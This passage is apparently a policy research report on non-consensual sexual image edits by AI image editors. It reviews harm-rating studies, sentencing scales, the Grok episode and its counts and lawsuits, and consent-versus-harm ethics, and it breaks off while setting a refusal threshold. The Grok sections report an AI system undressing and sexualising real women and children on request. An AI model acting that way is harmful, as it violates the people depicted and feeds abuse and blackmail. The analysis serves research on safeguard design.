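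### Victims whose harm raters discount

Eaton, Scott and colleagues, in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, tested whether the victim's sex and race affect how much harm people see. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one of six AI-generated nudes of invented Black, East Asian or white women or men. They asked participants to imagine that someone had made the picture from a real person's clothed photograph and posted it on social media, and then to rate the harm from 1 to 5.

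Participants saw slightly less harm to men than to women, both from making the image (4.04 against 4.17) and from sharing it (4.07 against 4.22). The victim's race made no difference overall, but American participants saw less harm in making an image of the Black woman (3.78) than of the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). The researchers found no comparable effect among British or Australian participants.

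The difference between men and women is small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. In the American data, the difference between the Black and white women is larger, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but it is less certain because only one picture represented each group and the faces differed. The researchers report that the overall pattern of results held when they allowed for how old, attractive and realistic the person looked, but something else about the faces could still have affected the results.

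Other experiments also found lower ratings of harm for some victims. In the first experiment by Fido and colleagues, 290 British adults rated the harm about half a point lower on a seven-point scale for male victims than for female ones. They also rated it about half a point lower for a celebrity than for a barista, a difference that came almost entirely from male raters. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* describes a study of 321 people that compared victims whose face appears in a deepfake with victims whose body does. Participants expected less harm to the person whose body was used and blamed that person more, especially if the description called them a sex worker.

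The lower ratings for men could be partly accurate, since male victims in the YouGov survey reported less harm than female victims did. But that average is a poor guide to the harm suffered by a particular man who is being blackmailed. None of these studies suggests that Black women suffer less from NSII. Eaton and colleagues connect the result to a stereotype of Black women as less vulnerable, but did not test that explanation.

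Raters may discount the harm partly because they blame the victim. In the first British experiment, raters who blamed the victim more also tended to see less harm. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention* (Parton and Rogers, 2026) covered 31 studies and reviews of IBSA and found that people blame victims more when the victims took the pictures themselves. Ratings from older research on real images may therefore not apply to NSII.

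If a developer used the American averages from the three-country experiment as weights, making a fake of a Black woman would count for 8 per cent less than making the same fake of a white woman. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, it would count for 11 per cent less, because a rating scale has no natural zero. Either way, the system would protect Black women less because of other people's attitudes. The weights would also depend on who took part, since men saw less harm than women did, and Americans saw less than Britons or Australians.

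The experiments are still useful for comparing acts, such as making an image and sharing it. A developer can use those comparisons while giving every adult victim the same weight.

### Sentences as a scale

Courts already have to grade harm. The 2023 version of the Sentencing Council's guideline for England and Wales, *Disclosing or threatening to disclose private sexual images*, had three levels of harm. The lowest was limited distress, and the highest included very serious distress, significant psychological harm and a considerable practical impact on the victim. For the most culpable offenders, the starting points were 12 weeks, 26 weeks and one year in custody, from the lowest level to the highest. The sentence therefore roughly doubled with each level, whereas rating scales don't provide ratios between levels.

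These sentences also depend on how blameworthy the offender is. The starting point was twelve weeks both for the least culpable offenders who caused the most serious harm and for the most culpable who caused limited harm. Wide circulation and repeated threats counted towards culpability, although both probably make the harm worse too. Courts also assess distress after the event, whereas a developer has to predict it from a photograph and a request.

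The guideline is also out of date. It was written for an offence that did not cover fake images. According to the Sentencing Council, that offence was repealed on 31 January 2024, and the guideline now applies only to offences committed before then.

Maximum sentences are an even cruder measure. The maximum in the 2023 guideline was two years, the same as for voyeurism in the Sentencing Council's *Sexual Offences Act 2003, s.67*. This may mean lawmakers thought the worst cases of each were about equally serious, but it doesn't measure how serious ordinary cases are.

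When an offence is new, officials often borrow a severity scale from an older one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2025) responds to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against non-consensual intimate imagery, by proposing changes to the guideline on threatening or harassing communications. CyberScoop reports that the commission asked the public whether sharing deepfake pornography should count as harassment, blackmail or sending obscene material to minors. The choice could change the sentence a great deal, even with no new evidence about the harm.

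A crime harm index weights each recorded crime, typically by the number of days in prison that a sentencing guideline recommends. Under the 2023 guideline, a case could count for anything from no days (for a community order) to 365. But an index usually gives each type of offence a single weight, so it would give a picture of someone in underwear the same weight as a nude used for blackmail if both fell under the same offence. This makes it better suited to comparing police districts than individual edited images.

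### Money and lost health

Governments sometimes estimate what a type of crime costs by adding up lost earnings, medical treatment, police time and the victims' lost health. Economists often value the lost health using quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction of that. The average loss per victim is the share of victims whose health suffers, multiplied by how much their quality of life falls and by how long the fall lasts.

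For example, 33.4 per cent of IBSA victims in the YouGov survey reported harm to their mental health. If their quality of life fell by 0.15 for six months, the average loss across all victims would be about 9 days of full health each. If the fall lasted three years, it would be about 55 days. The fall of 0.15 and the durations are assumptions, and the 33.4 per cent covers all forms of IBSA. The duration is the hardest to estimate. Parton and Rogers cite research in which some victims were still suffering the consequences more than ten years later.

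This is in principle the most useful scale for a developer, because it can express the harm to victims and the loss to wrongly refused users in the same unit. However, the data needed to apply it to fakes are missing. Without a clinical study of people depicted in fakes, an economist would have to use the health loss estimated for another offence, and the result would depend mostly on which offence they chose.

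The method also has biases. Counting lost earnings gives more weight to well-paid victims and very little to children. The method assigns no harm to cases where the victim never finds out and suffers no consequences.

### What could make an image more harmful

Seven features could plausibly raise severity. The evidence for them is uneven, and the developer can see only some of them.

| Feature | Main evidence | Support | Can the developer see it? |
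|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | Raters in the study by Brigham and colleagues objected far more to sexual than to non-sexual videos | Good for sexual against non-sexual content; little evidence on degrees of undress | Yes |
| Realism | Some victims suffered because people believed the fake, but a label saying "fictional" did not make deepfake pornography seem less wrong | Mixed | Yes |
| Recognisability | Damage to a reputation requires that somebody recognises the victim | Reasonable, mostly by inference | Partly |
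| Age under 18 | Bullying at school and dependence on adults; no direct comparison with adult victims | Reasonable, mostly by inference | Partly |
| Spread | Three rating studies agree, and victims describe fear about who has seen the image | The best of the seven | Rarely, unless the tool also publishes the image |
| Relationship to the maker | Ratings point in different directions | Mixed | Rarely |
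| Threats | Interviews with victims and research on sexual extortion | Good, but the size of the effect is unknown | Only if the user mentions them |

Ratings are most likely to mislead about how the relationship between perpetrator and victim affects severity. People in the American survey were more tolerant of a partner than of a stranger, but a partner can also do more with the image. *The impact of proposed intimate image abuse offences on domestic violence* describes threats to share intimate images as a central way for abusers to keep control and stop victims from leaving. Questionnaires won't correct this mistake, because threats are notably absent from the validated measures of IBSA, according to Pak and colleagues.

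Some of the best evidence on severity concerns the spread of images and their use in threats, but these usually happen after the edit, when the developer can no longer see what is happening. It is therefore safer to grade an edit assuming the user may share the result than to treat it as private because the user hasn't mentioned sharing.

### A provisional ordering of five edits

Each of these edits starts from an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person who has not agreed to the change. They are listed from most to least severe.

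1. A sexual image of somebody under 18.
2. A realistic nude of an adult, when the conversation contains signs of blackmail or a plan to publish the image.
3. A realistic nude of an adult, with no sign of what the user will do with it.
4. A realistic picture of an adult in underwear or a sexual pose.
5. A picture of an adult in different everyday clothes.

The order is the same whether the adult is a man or a woman, Black or white, famous or unknown.

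The clearest gap in severity is between the last edit and the other four, although people may object even to an innocent picture if somebody made it for sexual pleasure. Sharing and threats both seem to worsen the harm, which is a good reason to rank the second edit as more severe than the third.

The order of the third and fourth is a guess, because none of the rating experiments described here compared them. A picture of someone in underwear shows less, but it may be more believable, and in some families or workplaces it could do just as much damage. A developer should probably treat the two as close in severity.

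The top two could also be in the wrong order in particular cases. An adult facing months of blackmail may well suffer more than a teenager whose classmate deletes the picture within an hour. The image of the minor ranks first because minors are probably more vulnerable and because many legal systems treat it as CSAM. A case that involves both an image of a minor and threats is more severe than either alone.

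These ranks don't measure how much more severe one edit is than another. If severity doubled at each step, roughly as custody did in the English guideline, the first edit would be only 16 times as severe as the fifth. That ratio is surely far too low, since changing somebody's coat in a photograph harms almost nobody.

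## What do people ask image editors to do to real people?

The best public evidence comes from Grok, the assistant built into the social network X. In early 2026, most of Grok's abusive edits there made a woman's clothing more revealing or replaced it with something sexual. Fewer than half removed clothing. This evidence covers only public replies in which Grok produced an image, so it leaves out refused requests and private use of image editors.

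### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X and Grok's developer xAI, announced a feature that let users edit pictures on X with one click. Use surged from 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, many of them after users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs.

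AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, reports that 53 per cent of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal attire. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts, and according to The Guardian, nearly three-quarters were requests to add or remove clothing in images of real women or minors without their consent. Fortune (2026) reported that by 6 January, Malaysia's communications regulator was investigating and a Brazilian lawmaker had complained to federal prosecutors.

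On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users. On 14 January it added technical restrictions intended to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app or website.

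Complaints continued after these changes. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described explicit images that were still on the Grok platform. Those images may have been made before the changes, but in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026).

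### Investigations and lawsuits

Of the official investigations described here, only Canada's has produced a finding. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the privacy commissioner opened it on 15 January and published the results on 11 June. The commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI accepted some of the recommendations, but that the commissioner still considered X in breach. The commissioner cannot fine the companies or order them to change, and the office used the case to ask for both powers.

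Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has also warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom's rules may therefore cover an edit that Grok posts on X but not the same edit when a user makes it privately in the app. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's handling of illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

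The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The investigation was still pending in early December.

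In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued X, xAI (since renamed) and their parent company SpaceX on 23 November. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the states accuse the companies of deliberately removing standard safeguards to attract users. The states also allege that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images. No court has yet tested these claims.

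Victims have sued too. Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom says abusers used her school yearbook and homecoming photos. Jess Asato, the British MP who spoke about seeing an undressed image of herself, is suing xAI. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports that she wants the company to delete the images and prevent Grok from making more.

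### Why the counts differ

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a study by the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, is the source of the most widely quoted figure, three million sexualised images in 11 days. Conger and colleagues estimated 1.8 million for nearly the same period. Fontana and colleagues later found NSII in about 3 per cent of the conversations they analysed.

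| Count | Period | Examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
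| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations with a generated image | The user explicitly asked for NSII and Grok complied | 2.94–3.05% |

The three January counts are more consistent than the totals suggest. AI Forensics reports that 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire presented as women. If each image showed one person, about 43 per cent of all the images showed a woman in minimal attire, close to the 41 per cent that Conger and colleagues found.

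The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total is higher mainly because it also counted men and children and used a broad definition. The two extra days it covered explain little of the difference, since they added only about 200,000 images of any kind. Sampling error explains even less, because a random sample of 20,000 should give a percentage accurate to within one point.

None of these three counts measures NSII. The Center for Countering Digital Hate acknowledges that it did not see the requests or the original photographs, so its three million could include pictures of invented people, pictures that users edited of themselves, and beach photos in which the person was already wearing swimwear.

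The researchers found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The 23,000 figure is a central estimate, and an image of a child in swimwear can meet the researchers' definition of sexualised without legally being CSAM. The figure therefore doesn't support Vergnolle's statement that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. However, the researchers counted only people who were clearly under 18, so they probably missed some older teenagers.

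Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images was NSII, Grok posted 180,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

The 65 per cent figure from January and the 3 per cent figure from March measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much X's restrictions reduced NSII. All of Fontana and colleagues' data come from after the restrictions, and they write that they can't tell whether NSII became more or less common. Some decline is likely, though. For the rate to have stayed the same, only about one in 21 of the sexualised images in January could have been NSII, which is hard to reconcile with the requests that the Trinity researcher collected. Measuring the decline would require applying one definition to samples from both periods.

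### How firm is the 3 per cent?

Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times and collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041. An AI model that reads text and images flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for NSII and received it. One annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526.

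These 1,526 cases are 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed. In 57 of them, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94 per cent. This narrow range reflects only uncertainty about consent, and the estimate could be wrong in other ways.

The most important of these is missed cases. To test the model, three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. The model's reported detection rate of about 98 per cent seems to correspond to one missed case among the 100 it had cleared. In the full study, the model cleared 47,398 conversations. If it was wrong about one in every 100, the researchers missed about 470 cases, and the true share is about 4 per cent. A test on 100 cleared conversations is too small to show whether the model missed cases at that rate.

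The 1,436 conversations with missing images could also raise the figure, because X or the users may have deleted some of those images for being abusive. But even if all 1,436 conversations contained NSII, adding them to the confirmed cases would bring the share to just under 6 per cent.

The study also excludes requests that Grok refused. Its 3 per cent figure is the share of fulfilled image requests that were abusive, so it can't be used directly as the base rate, which covers all requests.

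### The kinds of edit

A language model sorted the edits in the confirmed conversations into 11 kinds. The most common were making clothing more revealing (60.4 per cent of conversations), changing the outfit to a sexualised one (54.1 per cent) and removing clothing (42.2 per cent). Next were specific costumes (28.4 per cent), added effects or props (25.5 per cent) and changes of pose or angle (20.2 per cent). The other five, which include changes to fabric, body shape and facial features, each appeared in 5 to 15 per cent.

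These percentages add up to 276 because a single edit can fit several categories. Replacing a woman's work clothes with swimwear, for example, makes her clothing more revealing and also sexualises her outfit. Users also ask for several changes at once. Three-quarters of the conversations matched at least two categories, 21 per cent matched one, and 4 per cent matched none.

The published percentages may be slightly too low. They imply an average of 2.76 categories per conversation, which Fontana and colleagues report for a stricter scoring rule. Their main rule gives an average of 2.94, and under it the share involving removal of clothing would be about 48 per cent, not 42.

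Under either rule, more than half of the conversations fell outside the category for removing clothing, which includes clothes that were only partly opened. So a filter that looks for nudity in the finished image would probably miss much of this abuse. To catch it, a developer has to consider whether an edit sexualises a real person.

The January restrictions may partly explain this mix. If Grok refused most requests for nudity and granted many milder ones, the fulfilled requests would be milder overall than the full set of requests. The figures are therefore a good guide to what Grok's safeguards allowed in February and March, but less useful for judging what users wanted.

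Fontana and colleagues also conclude that users often reach a sexual image gradually, through small edits. The categories support the claim about small edits, but the evidence for a gradual build-up is weaker, because a conversation can match three categories after a single request. The records averaged about three posts each, typically an earlier post, the request and Grok's reply, so they would often miss the start of a long series. Some requests were clearly follow-ups to an earlier result, but the study doesn't report how many steps users typically took.

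A safeguard should account for such a series of edits anyway. If it compares each new image only with the previous one, every change may look minor, even when the final picture is very different from the original photograph. Comparing each result with the original avoids this, provided the system can still find the original after a user saves an edited picture and uploads it again.

### Who appears in the images, and who asks for them

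Users targeted one person in 85.9 per cent of the conversations. Of the people targeted, 80.9 per cent presented as feminine, which is lower than the 99 per cent estimated for pornographic deepfake videos. Political mockery may be one reason, since the men targeted most often included national leaders and business figures.

Content creators made up 25.1 per cent of the targets, celebrities 23.9 per cent and private individuals 22.7 per cent. These shares are rough because a model labelled the roles, and only 52 per cent of the labels the researchers checked were correct. The model often confused private individuals with content creators. Fontana and colleagues regard their figure for private individuals as conservative because the model may have put some of them in other categories. But it could also have labelled some little-known content creators as private individuals, so the true share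 could be higher or lower.

A small group of users made many of the requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 per cent of those who had Grok generate an image. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2 per cent of the total, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3 per cent.

Suspending repeat offenders would therefore help but not be enough. If X had suspended every user after their first confirmed case, and none had opened a new account, it would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45 per cent. This may understate the benefit, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations, and some users with one recorded case had probably made other requests.

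### What happens in private

Public conversations can't show what people do in an app or a private chat. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the standalone Grok app could still undress real people after X introduced restrictions on 14 January, but how often users did this is unknown.

Private requests could be more explicit, because nobody else sees them. They could also involve more classmates, colleagues and former partners, since a user who wants to keep an image secret has no reason to choose somebody famous. But some of the abuse on X may happen because it is public, for example when a user replies to a woman's own photograph to humiliate her. The public data can't establish whether NSII makes up a larger or smaller share of private edits than of public ones.

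Researchers have had trouble studying even the public part. X refused Fontana and colleagues official access to data, so they relied on their own accounts. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems.

A developer could fill much of this gap by having trained reviewers label a random sample of the edits users request on its own service, including refused ones. The sample would need to be large. If one request in 1,000 were abusive, 50,000 requests would contain only about 50 cases, enough for a rough estimate of the total but not for a reliable breakdown by kind of edit. Because reviewers would see private photographs, the developer should first remove account details and limit who can see the images.

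## Should severity or lack of consent decide what a model refuses?

Lack of consent should define which sexual images of real people a model must not make. The more severe the potential harm, the less doubt about consent the model should accept before refusing. Both criteria matter because a model can't observe consent, which makes a rule based only on consent hard to apply, and a rule based only on harm seems to permit sexual images of people who never find out about them.

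### The argument from consent

The fullest version of the consent view comes from Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*. With a fifth step added, it becomes a rule for image editors:

1. Making a sexual image of a person requires that person's consent, even if they have already consented to sex.
2. An edited photograph is still an image of the person in it.
3. Adding sexual content to an ordinary photograph turns it into a sexual image, so it now requires consent.
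4. Making the image without consent therefore wrongs the person, whether or not any harm follows.
5. A model should not make images that wrong people in this way, so it should refuse whenever consent is absent.

Benn's example for the first step is a hidden camera in a rented flat, where the guests agreed to have sex but not to be filmed. The second step rests on two connections between people and their photographs. A photograph usually looks like the person, and it exists because that person was in front of the camera. Both connections can survive editing. Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and the results were still portraits of their customers. Benn accepts that a photograph's connection to the person can break, for instance if only one pixel of the original remains.

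The third step uses the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which a picture is pornography if most of its intended audience can reasonably be expected to use it as pornography. The same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*.

An act can wrong somebody without harming them. For example, a trespasser who damages nothing still wrongs the owner. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, imagines a man who is owed £50 and steals the debtor's chequebook to forge a cheque for exactly that amount. He receives only what he is owed, but the decision to pay belonged to the debtor. Kirkpatrick argues that somebody who makes a deepfake takes over another person's decision in much the same way.

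De Ruiter (2021) uses a slightly different test in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. De Ruiter argues that people's faces and voices are so central to who they are that others should not manipulate realistic footage of them in ways they would object to. The test depends on the person's "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval", so brightening a colleague's face in a team photograph without asking would normally be acceptable. The two tests nearly always give the same result for sexual edits, because most people would object to them.

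### The argument from harm

On the harm view, a deepfake is wrong when it harms somebody, and a developer should refuse a request more readily as the expected harm rises. Expected harm depends on how likely the request is to be abusive and how badly the image would hurt the person depicted.

This view is attractive mainly because it accounts for what legitimate users lose when a model refuses their requests. On a large service, even a low false refusal rate means refusing millions of legitimate requests a week. Some of those users would lose little, but others, such as a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it, would lose a useful tool. The consent argument provides no way to decide how many such users a developer may turn away to prevent one abusive image.

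The harm view also explains why some deepfakes seem acceptable. Kirkpatrick, who thinks the view is incomplete, gives the example of a clearly labelled deepfake that teaches people how manipulation works.

### Consent that a model cannot see

The fifth step of the consent argument causes the most trouble in practice. A system that refuses unless the user proves consent will block adults editing pictures of themselves, but one that refuses only when something shows that consent is missing will let most abuse through.

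Refusing all sexual edits may turn away fewer people who want to edit pictures of themselves than it seems. Only a small share of the users who got sexual edits from Grok in public wrote as if they were the person in the picture. That share could be much higher in private, where people may be more willing to make sexual pictures of themselves.

A user's statement that the woman in the photograph agreed is only evidence of consent. Accepting a website's terms and conditions isn't consent either, since, as Benn points out, people rarely understand them and often can't refuse them in practice. Benn also argues that nobody can give this kind of consent for someone else. A nominated relative may agree to surgery for an unconscious patient but not to pornography of them. For the same reason, a parent can't agree on behalf of a child. So the system doesn't need to ask about consent when the person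 depicted is under 18, and the main uncertainty is the person's age.

"Sexual" is also hard to define. Rea's definition depends on the intended audience, which an image editor usually can't identify. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be for a holiday album or a pornographic website. A developer can list the poses and types of clothing that count as sexual, but the list will misclassify some pictures. Even someone who cares only about consent therefore has to work with probabilities.

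Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, questions whether sexual images deserve special treatment, arguing that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. If so, a developer would have to require consent for every kind of deepfake or find another reason to treat sexual ones differently. A good reply is that people who accept sex work usually do so because the performers consent. They can also believe that consent matters more for sex than for most other things, as Benn's surgery example suggests many people do.

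Extending the consent requirement to every edit would be a mistake. Kirkpatrick defends a general right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of someone's face or voice as raw material for new synthetic media. He would let a hobbyist paint a celebrity from a photograph, because the painter interprets the subject, but would not let software simulate the celebrity without permission. Taken literally, this right could require an editor to get a wedding guest's permission before opening her closed eyes in a group photograph.

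### Private images and the "pervert's dilemma"

The hardest case for the harm view is an image that nobody except its maker ever sees. Most people think that an ordinary sexual fantasy about somebody is permissible but that making a deepfake of the same scene is wrong. The philosopher Carl Öhman imagines a deepfake made from somebody's public videos with technology that guarantees that the person can never find out and that nobody can pass the deepfake on. It is then hard to explain why making it is worse than having the fantasy, a puzzle Öhman called the "pervert's dilemma" (summarized on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020).

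One answer to Öhman's imaginary case is that no real technology can guarantee that an image stays private. *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn and Toparlak, 2024) points out that a maker can share a digital file on purpose or by accident, and that hackers can steal it. The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* also treats the chance that an image becomes public as a crucial difference between making it and imagining it. A developer who follows the harm view should therefore count the risk of a leak, which would rule out many images described as private. But this doesn't resolve the imaginary case, and it makes the wrong depend on how well the maker protects the file.

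Öhman's own solution is to consider deepfake pornography as a whole practice. A single secret video may be no worse than a fantasy, but the practice helps to degrade women. Kirkpatrick objects that a secret sexual deepfake would also wrong a rich, straight, white man. The objection is fair, but Öhman's solution suits developers better than individuals, because a developer's policy may cover millions of requests, while one person's video hardly changes a practice. If developers used this solution as their only basis for refusals, however, men would have less protection.

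In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe sexual deepfakes as "virtual domination", in which the maker turns a particular woman into a digital toy that does whatever he wants. They count this as a harm. If it harms her even when she never learns of it, the harm view forbids private images too. But researchers can't measure such a harm by asking victims how they are, so the view becomes much harder to test against evidence.

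Kirkpatrick answers that a fantasy stays in the mind, while a deepfake uses the person's likeness to make something that exists outside it. This is a real difference, but a detailed pencil drawing also exists outside the mind. Kirkpatrick would reply that an artist interprets a face while software processes it. It isn't obvious why this distinction should matter so much to the person depicted, especially if the drawing and the deepfake look equally realistic.

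### Should a model help with private images?

These difficulties make a good case for allowing private creation. Story and Jenkins, whose work Kirkpatrick discusses, argue that distributing a sexual deepfake tampers with the victim's social identity, or how other people know and treat her. An image that nobody else sees doesn't do this, so they conclude that making one for private use is not obviously wrong in itself. FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, an article from a Canadian privacy group, adds that sexual fantasy is important to people's lives and that some people express it in text or pictures. It cites the psychologist David Ley, who has observed that men who make fake pornography are more often driven by loss, shame, hope and fantasy than by misogyny. Kirkpatrick believes that private deepfakes are wrong but acknowledges an "intuition stalemate" with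 people who disagree.

This is a stronger argument against criminal penalties than against refusals. A user whose request is refused can still fantasize and doesn't face prison. The developer only declines to make a picture and doesn't search anyone's home or diary. Ley's observation may be a reason for sympathy, but a man who misses his former girlfriend still needs her permission to make a sexual image of her. The developer also can't check whether a user who promises to keep the image secret will do so.

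People who wouldn't mind are a smaller problem for the harm view, because a developer can't identify them in advance and has to plan for the average case. A bigger problem is that a developer may underestimate the harm to some people. Kirkpatrick imagines a deepfake that copies a pornographic actor's real scene frame by frame, using a body double and the actor's face. It reveals nothing new, so a developer might expect little harm. Kirkpatrick thinks the actor is still wronged, because the actor agreed only to the original film. Under the harm view, this actor would get weak protection, and the biases found in studies of harm ratings could weaken it further.

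### Satire of public figures

Public figures have to put up with ridicule, including ridicule they hate. De Ruiter's test conflicts with this, because many politicians would object to any realistic satire of themselves. De Ruiter accepts that nobody has a right to control every portrayal, but the test would still rule out much non-sexual political comedy. This is another reason to limit a strict consent rule to sexual images.

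Sexual satire is a harder case. Suppose a politician campaigns against pornography while secretly paying for it. A sexual picture of the politician could make a legitimate point about hypocrisy, and a label could prevent anybody from mistaking it for a real photograph. When Facebook announced a ban on deepfakes in 2020, it made an exception for parody and satire, which Rini and Cohen call "somewhat amorphous".

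A label doesn't remove every harm, though. Rini and Cohen retell a legend, which they think is almost certainly untrue, about the American politician Lyndon Johnson. He supposedly wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, knowing that nobody would believe it, to make him deny it. They imagine a modern version in which the victim of a deepfake has to call a press conference about a video that most people already think is fake. They use the term "illocutionary harm" for forcing somebody to speak when they don't want to. This definition is too broad on its own, because a fair cartoon can also force a politician to respond. Rini and Cohen limit it to illegitimate pressure, so they still need a separate way to tell legitimate satire from abuse.

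Requests for satire can also turn into requests for sexual humiliation. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a study of tweets about the war in Ukraine, found 190 requests for deepfakes of Vladimir Putin. Some asked for him as Hitler in a well-known film scene, but 30 asked for pornography of him with other men. Some users justified these requests by citing Putin's policies against LGBT people. But the joke relied on treating gay sex as shameful, so it also insulted gay people who had nothing to do with the war.

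A general-purpose editor should therefore allow non-sexual mockery of public figures but refuse realistic sexual images of them, even when the user calls the result satire. An exception for satire would be easy to abuse, particularly against women in politics, and the system can't reliably determine what a user intends. This rule would still allow most political jokes, such as an image of the politician in the example hiding a stack of magazines behind a campaign poster. A crude sexual cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph is a harder case, because it can still humiliate the person, but refusing it would restrict an old form of political speech. The rule would also block some worthwhile satire, which matters more if a few companies provide most of the tools.

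### Combining consent and severity

The combined position forbids sexual images of identifiable people who have not agreed to them, regardless of the expected harm. If a user mentions that the woman in a photograph doesn't know about the request, the system should refuse to make a sexual edit, even a mild one that she would probably never see. Celebrities and pornographic actors get the same protection as anyone else.

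Usually the facts will be less certain. It may be unclear whether the person is real, is an adult or has agreed, or whether the edit is sexual. The more severe the potential harm, the less doubt is acceptable. Suppose a user says that a photograph shows her and asks to see herself in a swimsuit from a shop. She could be lying, but the picture would be fairly mild, so the system can reasonably go ahead. If she asks for a realistic nude instead, the same chance that she is lying is a much stronger reason to refuse. Even a small chance that the person in the photograph is 16 should be enough to refuse.

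This division fits Kirkpatrick's account, in which taking over someone's likeness is the primary wrong and the resulting harms are further wrongs. It is also compatible with Benn's view that some violations of consent are worse than others. Benn suggests that violations against children may be worse because adults have special obligations to people who depend on them.

Under the combined position, severity must also include the wrong of creating an image without consent, even if the image does no harm. If severity counted only expected harm, a system could accept a great deal of doubt about consent for any image that the victim was unlikely to discover. A survey can't determine how much weight this wrong should have, and people who disagree about Öhman's case will probably weigh it differently.

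A supporter of the consent view would still object that a developer using this system knowingly risks making abusive images to avoid inconveniencing other users. The woman in such an image is wronged however unlikely abuse seemed. The developer could meet part of this objection by refusing realistic nudes of real people unless it has reliable proof of consent, while accepting more doubt about consent for edits to clothing and poses. But it can't remove all risk without also refusing many harmless edits.

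Someone who holds the harm view would object that the system would refuse some images that would never have hurt anybody, denying real users edits they wanted. They could also fairly complain that no measurement supports the extra weight given to a harmless wrong. The developer would have to defend that weight as a moral choice and explain why a person's say over sexual images of themselves justifies refusing some harmless edits.

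## How would severity set a refusal threshold?

A system should refuse an edit when the expected harm of making it exceeds the expected loss from refusing. The refusal threshold, meaning the probability of abuse above which the system should refuse, therefore falls as severity rises. It depends only on the ratio between the harm of one missed abuse and the loss from one false refusal. That ratio is poorly known, but many decisions stay the same even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

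### The rule

Let p be the probability that a request is abusive, H the harm if the system carries out an abusive request, and B the loss to a legitimate user whom it refuses. H includes the wrong of making a sexual image without consent, not just the consequences. If the system goes ahead, the expected harm is pH. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − p)B, because only legitimate users lose something that counts. The system should therefore refuse when

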